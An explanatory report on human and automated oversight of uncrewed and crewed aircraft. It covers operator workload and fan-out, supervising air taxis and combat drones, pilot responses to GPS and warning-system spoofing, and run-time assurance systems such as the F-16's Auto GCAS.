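The transponder, which identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, had also shut down to save power. The pilot told controllers that he had lost the link but not that the aircraft had descended below its protected airspace, and neither side declared an emergency. Controllers cleared other traffic from the airspace below as a precaution.

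The NTSB gave the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor as the probable cause. It listed the unresolved lockups, inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's weak supervision of the programme as contributing factors. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console has no such lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had also not completed the training on handing over control.

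The finding is accurate about what happened that night, but it understates the lever's role. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft flown for the US Coast Guard had stopped in the same way when control switched between positions, and that crew restarted it. If skipping one step can shut down the engine, it will happen again. After Nogales, engineers proposed blocking the transfer whenever the lever positions don't match. This is a better safeguard than the checklist because it also works when the pilot is in a hurry, although in 2007 the NTSB had not yet been able to assess the change.

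Three months after Nogales, another remote pilot stopped an engine by mistake. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*, a pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada pressed the wrong switch while trying to retract the landing gear, and the aircraft crashed.

### How many aircraft one person can handle

Companies that plan to fly uncrewed air taxis and cargo aircraft want each operator to look after several, because paying one pilot per aircraft would remove much of the saving. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can operate, which they called the fan-out:

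fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

If an aircraft can fly unattended for 90 seconds and each interaction takes 10 seconds, the fan-out is 90/10 + 1 = 10. The operator attends to one aircraft while the other nine fly unattended.

The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that an operator with ten such aircraft is always busy and that each aircraft needs attention exactly when its turn comes. Olsen and Goodrich also warned that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, partly because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If the interactions in the example rose from 10 seconds to 15, the fan-out would drop from 10 to 7.

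The number of robots one person can manage depends heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early study with simulated robots in which adding more than about eight brought diminishing returns. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the limit at eight to twelve. *GURU* (2026) reports that in field studies for DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person supervised 100 air and ground robots, but the person's measured workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload.

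These numbers don't apply to passenger aircraft. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a neglected robot drives until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for instructions, so a late operator loses some time. An aircraft with a failing engine can't stop and wait, so the number that matters is how many aircraft the operator can handle when one has a problem, or when two do at once.

### When several aircraft need help together

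Suppose an operator has three aircraft, and each needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two need it at a given moment is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1³ = 0.1%. Two or more therefore need attention at once 2.8% of the time, or about 100 seconds in every hour. This share rises to 5.2% with four aircraft and 26% with ten, the number that the fan-out estimate allows.

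In practice, a single cause often creates problems for several aircraft at once. A thunderstorm can force every aircraft in the area to divert at the same time, and jamming can cut all their links. A frozen console, like the one at Nogales, would affect every aircraft the operator was flying from it. Aircraft of the same type also share any software fault.

Suppose each of the three aircraft still needs attention 10% of the time on average, but half of that comes from storms, which occur 5% of the time and require attention to all three aircraft throughout. Two or more aircraft now need attention at once 5.8% of the time, about twice as often as before. All three need it at once 5% of the time, up from 0.1%. A test that gives the operator one problem at a time will miss most of this danger.

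Sharing aircraft between operators helps when problems arise independently. If two operators each have three aircraft, at least one operator will have two or more needing attention at once 5.5% of the time. If they share all six, more than two aircraft will need attention at once only 1.6% of the time. However, an operator who picks up a colleague's aircraft first has to find out what it is doing, and a storm that affects all six will overwhelm both operators.

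### The load of routine radio calls

An operator can be overloaded without an emergency. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) modelled the radio calls that one remote pilot would make for a fleet of air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. They took the length of a call from an earlier NASA simulation, in which 12 licensed pilots managed four or twelve aircraft. A request, the controller's answer and the pilot's confirmation together took about 14 seconds. They simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size from four to twelve aircraft.

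| Aircraft | Time spent on calls | Average wait before a call | Average longest queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s | 1.4 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s | 2.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s | 5.3 calls |

The wait grows much faster than the workload. In this model, if the operator is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait is the length of one call multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ). When the operator is busy half the time, the average wait is about the length of one call, and at 80% it is four times as long. In one simulated run with twelve aircraft, the operator talked for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

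Earlier research cited by Saephan and Sadler found that operators do worse when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. On that basis, six to ten aircraft would be about right, and four would leave the operator with too little to do. But the model covers only routine calls and leaves out emergencies, monitoring and the time needed to switch between aircraft, so the operator would be busier in practice. Saephan and Sadler also doubt that the 40% to 70% range applies to this kind of work. In the original simulation, pilots rated their workload with twelve aircraft near the top of the scale, and they often used the wrong call sign or frequency even with four.

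Link delay would add to the load. Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues (2022) tested how voice delays affect air traffic control, using NASA's estimates of 0.4 seconds each way for a ground link, 0.9 for a satellite link and 2.0 for a long satellite link. All three exceed the FAA's limit of 0.39 seconds. If the model didn't already include link delay, the longest delay would add about four seconds to each call. Twelve aircraft would then need calls slightly more often than one person could make them, and the queue would keep growing.

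### One supervisor for three air taxis

In January 2026, researchers from NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology presented a study of how many aircraft one person can monitor. Operators in their simulations consistently said that they could not watch several vehicles at once, and would need to leave routine work to automation so that they could deal with problems. They also saw static pictures of a display for ten vehicles, and thought that it would spread their attention too thinly. According to Aerospace America, the AIAA's magazine, the researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task". A consultant in the audience understood them to mean that more than four would be a problem, but one of the researchers, Michael Politowicz, said that the right number depends on what the operator has to do.

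The air taxi company Wisk, a subsidiary of Boeing, has chosen three aircraft per supervisor. Its four-passenger aircraft has no cockpit, so a supervisor on the ground is the only human fallback. In July 2026, Wisk (2026) announced that it had tested this arrangement with NASA. Supervisors at Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View oversaw simulated flights between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 km apart. Air traffic controllers in a NASA simulator handled these flights alongside conventional traffic, using their existing tools and procedures.

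The scenarios included missed approaches and landings at alternative airports. In some, a supervisor had to handle more than one emergency at a time. The teams measured how quickly supervisors answered the controllers, how long tasks were delayed, and how well the supervisors knew what was happening. They measured workload on two established rating scales, the NASA Task Load Index and the Bedford Workload Scale.

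These measures were sensible, and testing simultaneous emergencies was particularly useful, but Wisk's announcement gave no results for any of them. Wisk called the simulation proof that one supervisor can manage several flights safely. Ryan (2026), in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, more cautiously described it as an evaluation of whether one person could oversee three aircraft. Brinkmann, a journalist at Aerospace America, reported that the simulations lasted four days and that Wisk declined to give the number of flights. The supervisors came from Wisk, so they may have known the system better than future employees will.

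Four days is too short to demonstrate the reliability that passengers would need. If people handle *n* emergencies without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% after 100 perfect responses. Showing that supervisors fail no more than once in 10,000 emergencies, the rate in the earlier example of an airliner's safety target, would take about 30,000 emergencies without a failure. The simulation is therefore evidence that the arrangement is workable, but it doesn't show how often a supervisor would fail. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* adds some support by reporting a study in which pilots successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations, but it doesn't show the failure rate either.

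### Supervising uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets intended to fly with crewed fighters. In September 2026, one of their test pilots wrote in War on the Rocks that supervising them felt more like handling a dog than flying. Test pilots learn to treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction and stop it, but this software looks for its own solutions, so a surprising manoeuvre may be a good one. For example, if part of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a person might fly along the new boundary, while the software might cut the corner to cover more ground.

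The pilot also had to respond when the software did something unexpected and wrong. On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the software had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a marked area and choose which way to turn. When it turned inappropriately, the pilot ordered it onto a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout the flight, which won't be the case in combat.

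This makes faults harder to notice, because surprise is one of the main signs that something is wrong. The pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising such software on any aircraft. The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the software, express the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

Knowing the probability of a fault can help the operator, because the right response depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that on a training flight, a collision would be 100 times as bad as interrupting a good manoeuvre. The operator should then override the aircraft whenever the chance of a fault is more than about 1%. In combat, where interrupting the same manoeuvre could get a fighter pilot killed, the two mistakes might be equally bad, and the operator should override only if a fault is more likely than not.

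These probabilities would be hard to estimate, because surprising behaviour has, by definition, rarely been seen before. Operators who learn to expect surprises may also react more slowly to real faults. It would be safer to set limits that apply regardless of why the software did something, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft, and let operators use their judgement only within those limits.

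The supervisor may also be flying a fighter. If flying it takes 70% of the pilot's attention and supervising each uncrewed aircraft takes 10%, a pilot supervising three has no attention left for anything unexpected.

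## Attacks that mislead the operator or cut off control

An attacker can wait for the moment when the operator is least able to respond, whereas a random fault occurs then only by chance. Suppose an operator can never recover the vehicle during 1% of a flight, such as the last seconds before landing, but always can during the rest. The operator would save the vehicle from 99% of faults that occur at random times, but might never save it from an attacker who knows which moments to choose. Success rates from accident records and ordinary simulator tests are therefore a poor guide to how well operators handle attacks.

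An attacker can also falsify the evidence the operator relies on. A sensor that fails by chance usually disagrees with the others, but an attacker may be able to keep the false readings plausible. An attacker could also set off false alarms until the operator ignores the real ones.

If the operator is a remote pilot, an attacker may instead cut the radio link. The aircraft then follows its lost-link plan, but many aircraft need satellite navigation to do so. If interference affects both the link and the satellite signals, the pilot can't help and the aircraft may be unable to determine its position. A lost-link plan therefore needs a way to navigate without satellites if it has to work during an attack.

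### False signals in an Airbus simulator

Spoofing means sending false signals that a navigation or surveillance receiver accepts as real. In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how airline pilots respond to it. The 30 pilots were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been until recently, and the captains among them had a median of 19 years' commercial experience. Each pilot flew alone in a fairly basic simulator, with the experimenter pressing buttons on request. After a practice flight, each pilot flew three flights of about half an hour, with false signals affecting a different system on each flight.

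In one flight, the ground proximity warning system sounded a "pull up" alarm about 500 feet above the ground during a normal landing. Most of the pilots who abandoned the landing did so within 100 feet of the alarm, as their training required. Seven of the ten who landed anyway had recognised the alarm as false, and five of them said the good weather made them confident enough to ignore it.

In another, the collision avoidance system TCAS warned of aircraft that didn't exist. Pilots have to follow its instructions, and all but one did for as long as it gave them. Some switched it to a mode that shows traffic but gives no instructions, after an average of 4.5 instructions. Most pilots worked out that the traffic was false because it moved oddly, the alerts came too often and the controllers couldn't see it. Six pilots made extra manoeuvres to avoid it, and two returned to the departure airport.

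In the remaining flight, the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft's descent, led towards the far end of the runway. The aircraft was about 350 feet too high, but no alarm sounded. Many pilots noticed only when they could see the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is at the right height. Those who abandoned the landing did so at 930 feet on average, about a minute before touchdown.

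| System affected | What the 30 pilots did | Thought the aircraft was less safe |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | 20 abandoned the first landing, 12 eventually switched the system off | 14 |
| Collision avoidance | 15 turned it down, 11 switched it off | 28 |
| Glideslope | 26 abandoned the first landing | 19 |

The number who switched off the terrain warning is uncertain. Smith and colleagues' table of actions gives 12, but another passage gives 18.

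All the pilots handled the situations without a major incident, but the scenarios were designed to disrupt flights, not to cause crashes. The last column contains opinions about safety, not a measured change in the risk of an accident. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, so they were probably more suspicious than they would be at work. However, they had no second pilot to consult, and 26 of them felt the simulator limited them at least somewhat.

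The pilots' training for faults helped them only partly. With many ordinary faults, the aircraft's computers identify the problem and the crew follows a checklist. During the attacks, the pilots often knew that something was wrong but took a long time to work out what, and several pointed out that there was no checklist for false collision alerts. Smith and colleagues concluded that it is "unrealistic to rely on humans to plug the gap between safety and security".

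### Switching off a suspect warning

A pilot who switches off a collision warning system to stop an attacker's false instructions also loses protection against real traffic. The attacker has then disabled the system without gaining access to its controls.

Switching TCAS off can still be the safer choice. Some of the pilots said they normally receive at most one TCAS instruction a year. For a pilot who makes 500 flights a year, the chance of a real instruction on any one flight is then about 1 in 500. If leaving TCAS on would cause ten more false manoeuvres during a flight, switching it off is safer as long as each one is more than 1/5,000 as dangerous as missing a real instruction. That seems quite possible, because a sudden climb can injure people who aren't wearing seat belts and bring the plane close to other aircraft.

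However, the 1 in 500 figure applies to ordinary flights. After several false instructions, the aircraft may no longer be at the altitude controllers assigned, so it is more likely to meet real traffic. Turning the system down instead of off is a good compromise because the pilot still sees nearby aircraft but doesn't have to obey false instructions. Knowing when to turn it back up is difficult, though, because the pilot has no signal that an attack has ended.

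A pilot should be much more reluctant to ignore a terrain warning near the ground. Smith and colleagues estimated that abandoning a landing in a Boeing 737 cost about $77 in extra fuel at 2019 prices, plus about $139 for the second approach, not counting the delay. If hitting the ground is a million times as bad as a needless second approach, the pilot should obey unless the chance that the warning is real is below one in a million. Pilots may be that sure the warning is false if they can see flat ground and a clear runway, but they can't be that sure in cloud.

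Designers can make this choice less harmful by letting the crew switch off only the part receiving false data. The original ground proximity system measures height with a radio altimeter, while newer versions also compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the terrain. Many airliners let the crew switch off the map comparison and keep the older warnings. That helps if the satellite position is false, but not if the radio altimeter causes the false warning, as in the Oxford scenario.

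### Interference with airliners since 2023

False terrain warnings now also occur on real flights, usually because of interference with satellite navigation systems such as GPS. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that give the wrong position or time.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first published a safety bulletin on satellite navigation interference in March 2022 and has revised it four times. When it announced the second revision in November, EASA (2023) reported that the interference was becoming more intense and sophisticated, with more severe effects. The July 2026 revision, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (EASA, 2026), reported a further increase. The worst-affected areas are near conflicts and political tensions, including the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Middle East, the Baltic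 and the Arctic. EASA's recommendations are voluntary because it does not currently class the interference as an unsafe condition that would justify mandatory action.

Crews usually notice jamming at once, because systems lose their satellite signals. Spoofing can take longer to notice, which is why EASA considers it the greater safety risk. No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing. A spoofed aircraft may turn without a command or drift off its route while the display shows a believable position. A false time can cause errors in the fuel calculations and make the aircraft discard text messages from controllers. Some systems don't recover after the aircraft leaves the affected area, so an aircraft spoofed in cruise may still have the wrong position when it comes in to land.

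False "pull up" warnings have occurred in cruise, descent, approach and landing. In some cases, the crew climbed steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. EASA points out that a terrain warning takes priority over a traffic alert. This ranking makes sense when both are real, because the ground is usually the more certain danger. But when the terrain warning is false, the pilot may climb towards another aircraft while the system suppresses the alert about it.

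EASA mostly advises crews to look for evidence that doesn't come from satellites. It tells them to check their position with radio beacons on the ground, compare satellite time with another clock, and watch the navigation system's estimate of its uncertainty. An earlier version of the bulletin, from July 2024, listed symptoms of spoofing, including position sources that disagree, an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed, a shift in the time or date, and false terrain warnings.

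Crews should also report interference to controllers in standard phrases and listen to the radio for other crews' reports. Before flying into an affected area, airlines should check that the aircraft's backup systems work and that the substitute for any broken equipment doesn't depend on satellites. They should load enough fuel for a longer approach.

Equipment makers can remove some of this burden. African Pilot, a trade magazine, reported on a plan by EASA and the airline association IATA that calls for fewer false terrain warnings, portable spoofing detectors and receivers that recover quickly after interference. Reducing false warnings would probably help pilots most, because it doesn't require anyone to judge correctly within seconds.

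### Student pilots and false instruments

Pilots may notice an anomaly without suspecting an attack. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), 30 student pilots flew a simulated Cessna 172 in three scenarios with false navigation or speed readings. No alarm sounded, and no air traffic controller was there to tell them they were off course. The pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond, and all seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed.

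That assumption was more reasonable than it sounds, because in two of the three scenarios the experimenters falsified the airspeed, which an aircraft normally measures with a Pitot tube and not with GPS. A pilot whose airspeed indicator suddenly falls to zero should suspect the instrument. The pilots' responses in these scenarios are better judged by whether they checked other instruments, such as the engine gauges, before acting on the false reading. Some did not, and a few put the aircraft into a steep dive or nearly stalled it.

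The least experienced group took 52 seconds on average to respond, and the most experienced took 42. Durieux and colleagues report that experience had a statistically significant effect on response time (F = 221.90). But that is exactly the value produced by comparing the labels of the three experience levels (1, 2 and 3) with the three average times, which doesn't test whether the groups differed. The response times therefore don't establish that experience helps. It may well help, and experienced pilots were more likely to radio for assistance when unsure.

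One analyst also judged whether each pilot was looking for evidence to confirm a first guess, and found this about equally common at every level of experience. Durieux and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because they had not validated the method. If it is correct, pilots won't learn to question their first explanation just by flying more hours.

### Comparing the map with the camera

A drone's camera can give a remote pilot evidence similar to the view from a cockpit window. If spoofing makes the map show the drone in the wrong place, the camera still shows the ground actually below it. Mary Cummings and colleagues at Duke University tested whether operators could detect an attack by comparing the two.

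*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised simulated drones. The participants had to guide the drones to their targets, keep them out of hazard zones and count road intersections in the camera picture. Occasionally, a message warned that somebody might be spoofing one of the drones, and participants then compared that drone's camera picture with its reported position on the map. About half of the warnings were false.

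Participants had no formal training in the task but recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false warnings. They recognised both about as well with six drones as with three, although hazard zones did over three times as much damage with six. Doubling the number of drones would explain part of that increase, but participants also had less time to plan safe routes.

Elfar and colleagues recorded 641 checks and the features that participants compared.

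| Feature compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Comparisons of road patterns had the lowest error rate, but participants chose what to compare, so they may have used roads mainly where the roads were distinctive. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) instead examined the order of participants' actions. It found two main strategies, which did not differ significantly in how often they led to the right answer.

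These detection rates would be much less impressive if real attacks were rare. If only one warning in 100 were real, an operator with the same accuracy would, for every 100 warnings, correctly report an average of 0.78 attacks and mistake about 16 false warnings for attacks. Only about 5% of the reported attacks would be real. Sending the drone home after every reported attack would therefore end far more missions than the attacks themselves. A less disruptive response, such as a second check from a different place, would work better.

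The experiment also made spoofing easy to notice, because the message identified which drone to check and a spoofed drone had turned at least 30 degrees off course. It therefore tested whether people can confirm a suspected attack, not whether they would notice one unprompted. Confirming is still useful, because automatic detectors raise false alarms. But these detectors are most likely to miss attacks that build up slowly, and the operator would then get no prompt to look.

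Elfar and colleagues designed an aid for this problem. It plans the drone's route and advises the operator when to check the camera, even when no detector has raised a warning. It chooses these moments by treating the flight as a game against an attacker whose moves stay hidden until the operator makes a successful check. It also predicts how easily a person would confuse two places, based on people's ratings of 100 pairs of pictures. In one simulated mission, the aid could guarantee some chance of reaching the target under the worst possible attack only if the operator was allowed more than four checks.

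To test the aid, the researchers showed people a picture of the target and two other pictures, and asked which of the two they were less likely to confuse with the target. One came from places a spoofed drone might reach on the shortest route, the other from places it might reach on the route the aid rated safest. People with enough time tended to choose the picture from the safest route, as the aid predicted. People under a tight time limit had no such preference, and some said they had no time to look at both pictures. The aid is therefore promising for planned checks, but probably wouldn't help an operator who has only a few seconds. The researchers did not measure whether operators with the aid catch more attacks.

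### What the operator needs

Operators most need evidence that an attacker can't easily falsify along with the main instruments. A camera, a pressure altimeter or the view from the window can provide this when satellite signals are spoofed. Displays that look different may still share a source of error, since a tablet computer and the main navigation display may use the same satellite position. An inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's own movements, can also give a false position if it uses satellites to correct itself.

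Air traffic controllers may have the same problem. They can often tell a crew that it is off course, but some of their displays use the position the aircraft broadcasts, which spoofing can corrupt. EASA therefore recommends that controllers guide affected aircraft when they have radar or another independent source they have validated.

The operator also needs another way to fly or navigate that the attack hasn't affected. The glideslope scenario was fairly easy to manage because pilots had several. The 26 pilots who abandoned the landing chose among five alternatives, many without knowing exactly what was wrong. Nine used a GPS-based approach, which was a good choice in the simulator but might not be in the eastern Mediterranean. EASA wants countries to keep the glideslope and other ground-based aids working as a backup for satellites, but each system can back up the other only while an attacker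 is interfering with just one of them.

A procedure saves the operator from inventing a response under pressure. Smith and colleagues think pilots should handle an attack much as they handle a fault, which makes sense because they often can't tell the two apart. A suitable procedure might have the crew stop using the suspect system, compare independent sources and switch to a method that doesn't rely on that system's data. The procedure should also warn them that the problem may return or spread to other systems, which is more likely with an attacker than with a single broken part.

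Training can make pilots familiar with such procedures, and 28 of the 30 pilots in the Oxford study thought simulator training for attacks would be valuable. They were answering the person who ran the experiment, so their answers may be a little too favourable. Some worried that the training could teach pilots to distrust systems that are nearly always right. To avoid this, instructors would have to mix real warnings with false ones and give pilots a reliable way to tell them apart.

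### When the operator becomes a target

Some attacks work only because a person responds to them. If the pilot has to fly the climb, a false warning to pull up has no effect until the pilot obeys it. Pilots practise obeying immediately, and the better they have learned this, the more reliably a false warning will make them climb. Teaching them to hesitate would be dangerous, because a real warning leaves little time. It is better to make the warning harder to falsify, for example by having the computer compare readings from several kinds of sensor before sounding it.

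One argument for a human fallback is that people notice inconsistencies that no designer anticipated. The Oxford study supports this. Its pilots had no checklist for false traffic, but most recognized it as false by combining clues that the collision system didn't consider, such as the fact that controllers saw no aircraft. Similarly, no mountain rises much above 29,000 feet, so a pilot whose pressure altimeter shows 35,000 feet has good reason to doubt a terrain warning, even without having heard of spoofing.

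Once someone has noticed such an inconsistency, though, designers can often program a computer to check for it on every flight, and the computer won't get tired or distracted. A person is therefore most valuable against a new kind of attack, provided there is enough time and independent evidence to recognise it. Leaving known attacks to the pilot uses up attention that the pilot may need for a new one.

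## Automatic systems that take over when the human fails

A simple automatic system can serve as the backup when the human fails. Run-time assurance is a monitor that overrides the main controller when the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit. The main controller can be a pilot, ordinary software or a neural network, because the monitor only has to check where the vehicle is heading and whether it can still avoid crossing the limit.

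*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio three times for him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. At about the time of the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

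### How the monitor decides

The monitor has to check that the vehicle can still reach a state where it can stay safe, because a vehicle can be within its limits now and already be unable to avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can't brake in time. The car's safe state is to be stopped. If the brakes slow it at a rate *a*, a car at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so it is safe only while the wall is further away than that. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its safe state might be circling in clear air. A spacecraft's might be an orbit that keeps it away from other craft.

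Many times a second, the system checks the vehicle's position and motion and the main controller's proposed command. It predicts whether the backup could still reach a safe state if the vehicle followed that command until the next check and the backup took over only then. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still reach one. The system returns control once the danger has passed or, in some designs, only after a person has investigated the problem.

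Engineers can sometimes calculate all the safe states before the flight and store them. For a complicated vehicle this is often impractical, and the stored set tends to leave out states that are actually safe, so the on-board computer simulates the backup manoeuvre during the flight. The simulation gets less accurate the further ahead it runs. Some systems change the command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe. This is smoother than switching to a backup manoeuvre but takes more computing.

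The main advantage is that the safety case depends on the monitor and the backup, which can both be simple. Engineers can rewrite the main controller without verifying the safety system again. In theory, the safety guarantee holds whatever the main controller does. But it applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real vehicle behaves very differently.

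### The F-16's last-second pull-up

Crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the Air Force began using it on F-16s in late 2014. The system uses the aircraft's position and performance and a stored terrain map to keep predicting the path of a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. It starts the manoeuvre if that path would otherwise soon enter a safety buffer above the ground.

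A simplified example shows how late it can wait. An F-16 is diving at 45 degrees at 800 feet per second (about 475 knots) over flat ground, so it loses 566 feet of height every second. Rolling level takes one second. If the speed stays constant, the height lost in pulling up from a dive angle γ with a load of *n* times gravity is

(*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

which comes to about 1,400 feet at 5g.

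| Stage | Height needed | Equivalent time in the straight dive |
|---|---|---|
| Roll to wings level | 570 ft | 1.0 s |
| Pull up at 5g | 1,400 ft | 2.5 s |
| Margin | 850 ft | 1.5 s |
| Total | 2,820 ft | 5.0 s |

With this margin, the system takes over five seconds before impact. If it waited until 3.5 seconds, the aircraft would just scrape the ground. The pull-up lasts nearly five seconds but uses only as much height as 2.5 seconds of straight diving, because the aircraft descends more and more slowly. The monitor therefore has to predict the whole path rather than just compare the time to impact with the duration of the manoeuvre.

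The 1.5 seconds come from a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an attentive pilot would have acted before only 1.5 seconds were left, so an automatic pull-up after that point would not be a nuisance. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the system's first save, during a steep strafing attack, the pull-up started "at the very last possible second".

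The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or switch the system off. A setting for low flying uses smaller buffers, which gives less protection. These exceptions prevent dangerous or annoying manoeuvres, but they mean that a pilot who loses track of the ground while landing gets no help.

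### Why pilots leave it on

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers flew 141 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service. Psychologists also studied how pilots felt about it. Hobbs and colleagues reported that test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable. They liked that it flew the same recovery they had learned, and being able to switch it off made them more willing to trust it. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

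That is one person's prediction, but the designers were right to take it seriously, because a less cautious setting can save more people if fewer pilots switch the system off. If an early trigger prevented 99% of crashes but annoyed a fifth of pilots into switching it off, it would prevent about 79% overall. A later trigger that prevented 95% and led only 2% of pilots to switch it off would prevent about 93%.

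Kerianne Hobbs worked at the laboratory that helped develop the system and later led the task force behind AIAA's white paper on autonomy, so her account is well informed but not independent.

### What the number of saves shows

Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli business said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). This is the latest public count. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) already gave the same figures, so either the system has saved no F-16 since then or nobody has updated the public count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated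 page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and is probably older.

The count also depends on who decides what a save is. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) describes three incidents in which the system activated on F-22 fighters between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center thought all three should count. The combined total for the F-16 and F-22 is therefore either 13 or 15 aircraft.

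Nobody can know for certain what would have happened without the system. The Safety Center told Popular Science that in two cases from 2020, it started pulling up at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, and both pilots then regained consciousness and helped with the recovery. Some pilots wake up in time without it. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 that lacked Auto GCAS and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet. He regained consciousness after repeated radio calls from his wingman and landed safely, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

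Still, most of the credited saves are convincing because the system triggers so late. By the time it acts, an unconscious pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and pull hard within a second or two to avoid the crash. An earlier trigger would produce more activations but weaker evidence that each one prevented a crash.

A count of successes doesn't show how often the system fails, whether false pull-ups cause harm, or whether pilots take more risks because they feel protected. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type but doesn't explain the figure. A better test would compare crashes per flight hour in similar aircraft with and without the system. That would have been easiest while the Air Force was still installing it. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*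 reported that all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s had the system.

### An automatic landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin's Emergency Autoland flies a small aircraft to an airport, communicates with air traffic control and nearby aircraft, and lands without help. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots on board. Hackaday's *How Advanced Autopilots Make Airplanes Safer When Humans Go AWOL* reports that the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged by itself because of the dangerous conditions in the cabin. They could have switched it off but left it on because they didn't know the full extent of the problem.

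This was a sensible choice because lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing. In 2005 it disabled the pilots of Helios Airways Flight 522, a Boeing 737 that flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed. The King Air pilots could still watch the automation and intervene. Supervising one short landing, with an obvious reason to pay attention, is also much easier than watching an uneventful display for hours.

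The landing shows that the system can work in a real emergency, but the pilots might well have landed safely without it. One success is weak evidence of how reliable the system is. The landing also did not test what happens when nobody on board can correct a mistake, which is when such a system is most valuable.

### Controllers that learn

Auto GCAS follows rules that engineers can read and check, and it uses no machine learning. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, and even if engineers can see every number in a neural network, they may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. Hobbs and Li therefore consider run-time assurance the most likely way to get advanced controllers certified in the near term, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

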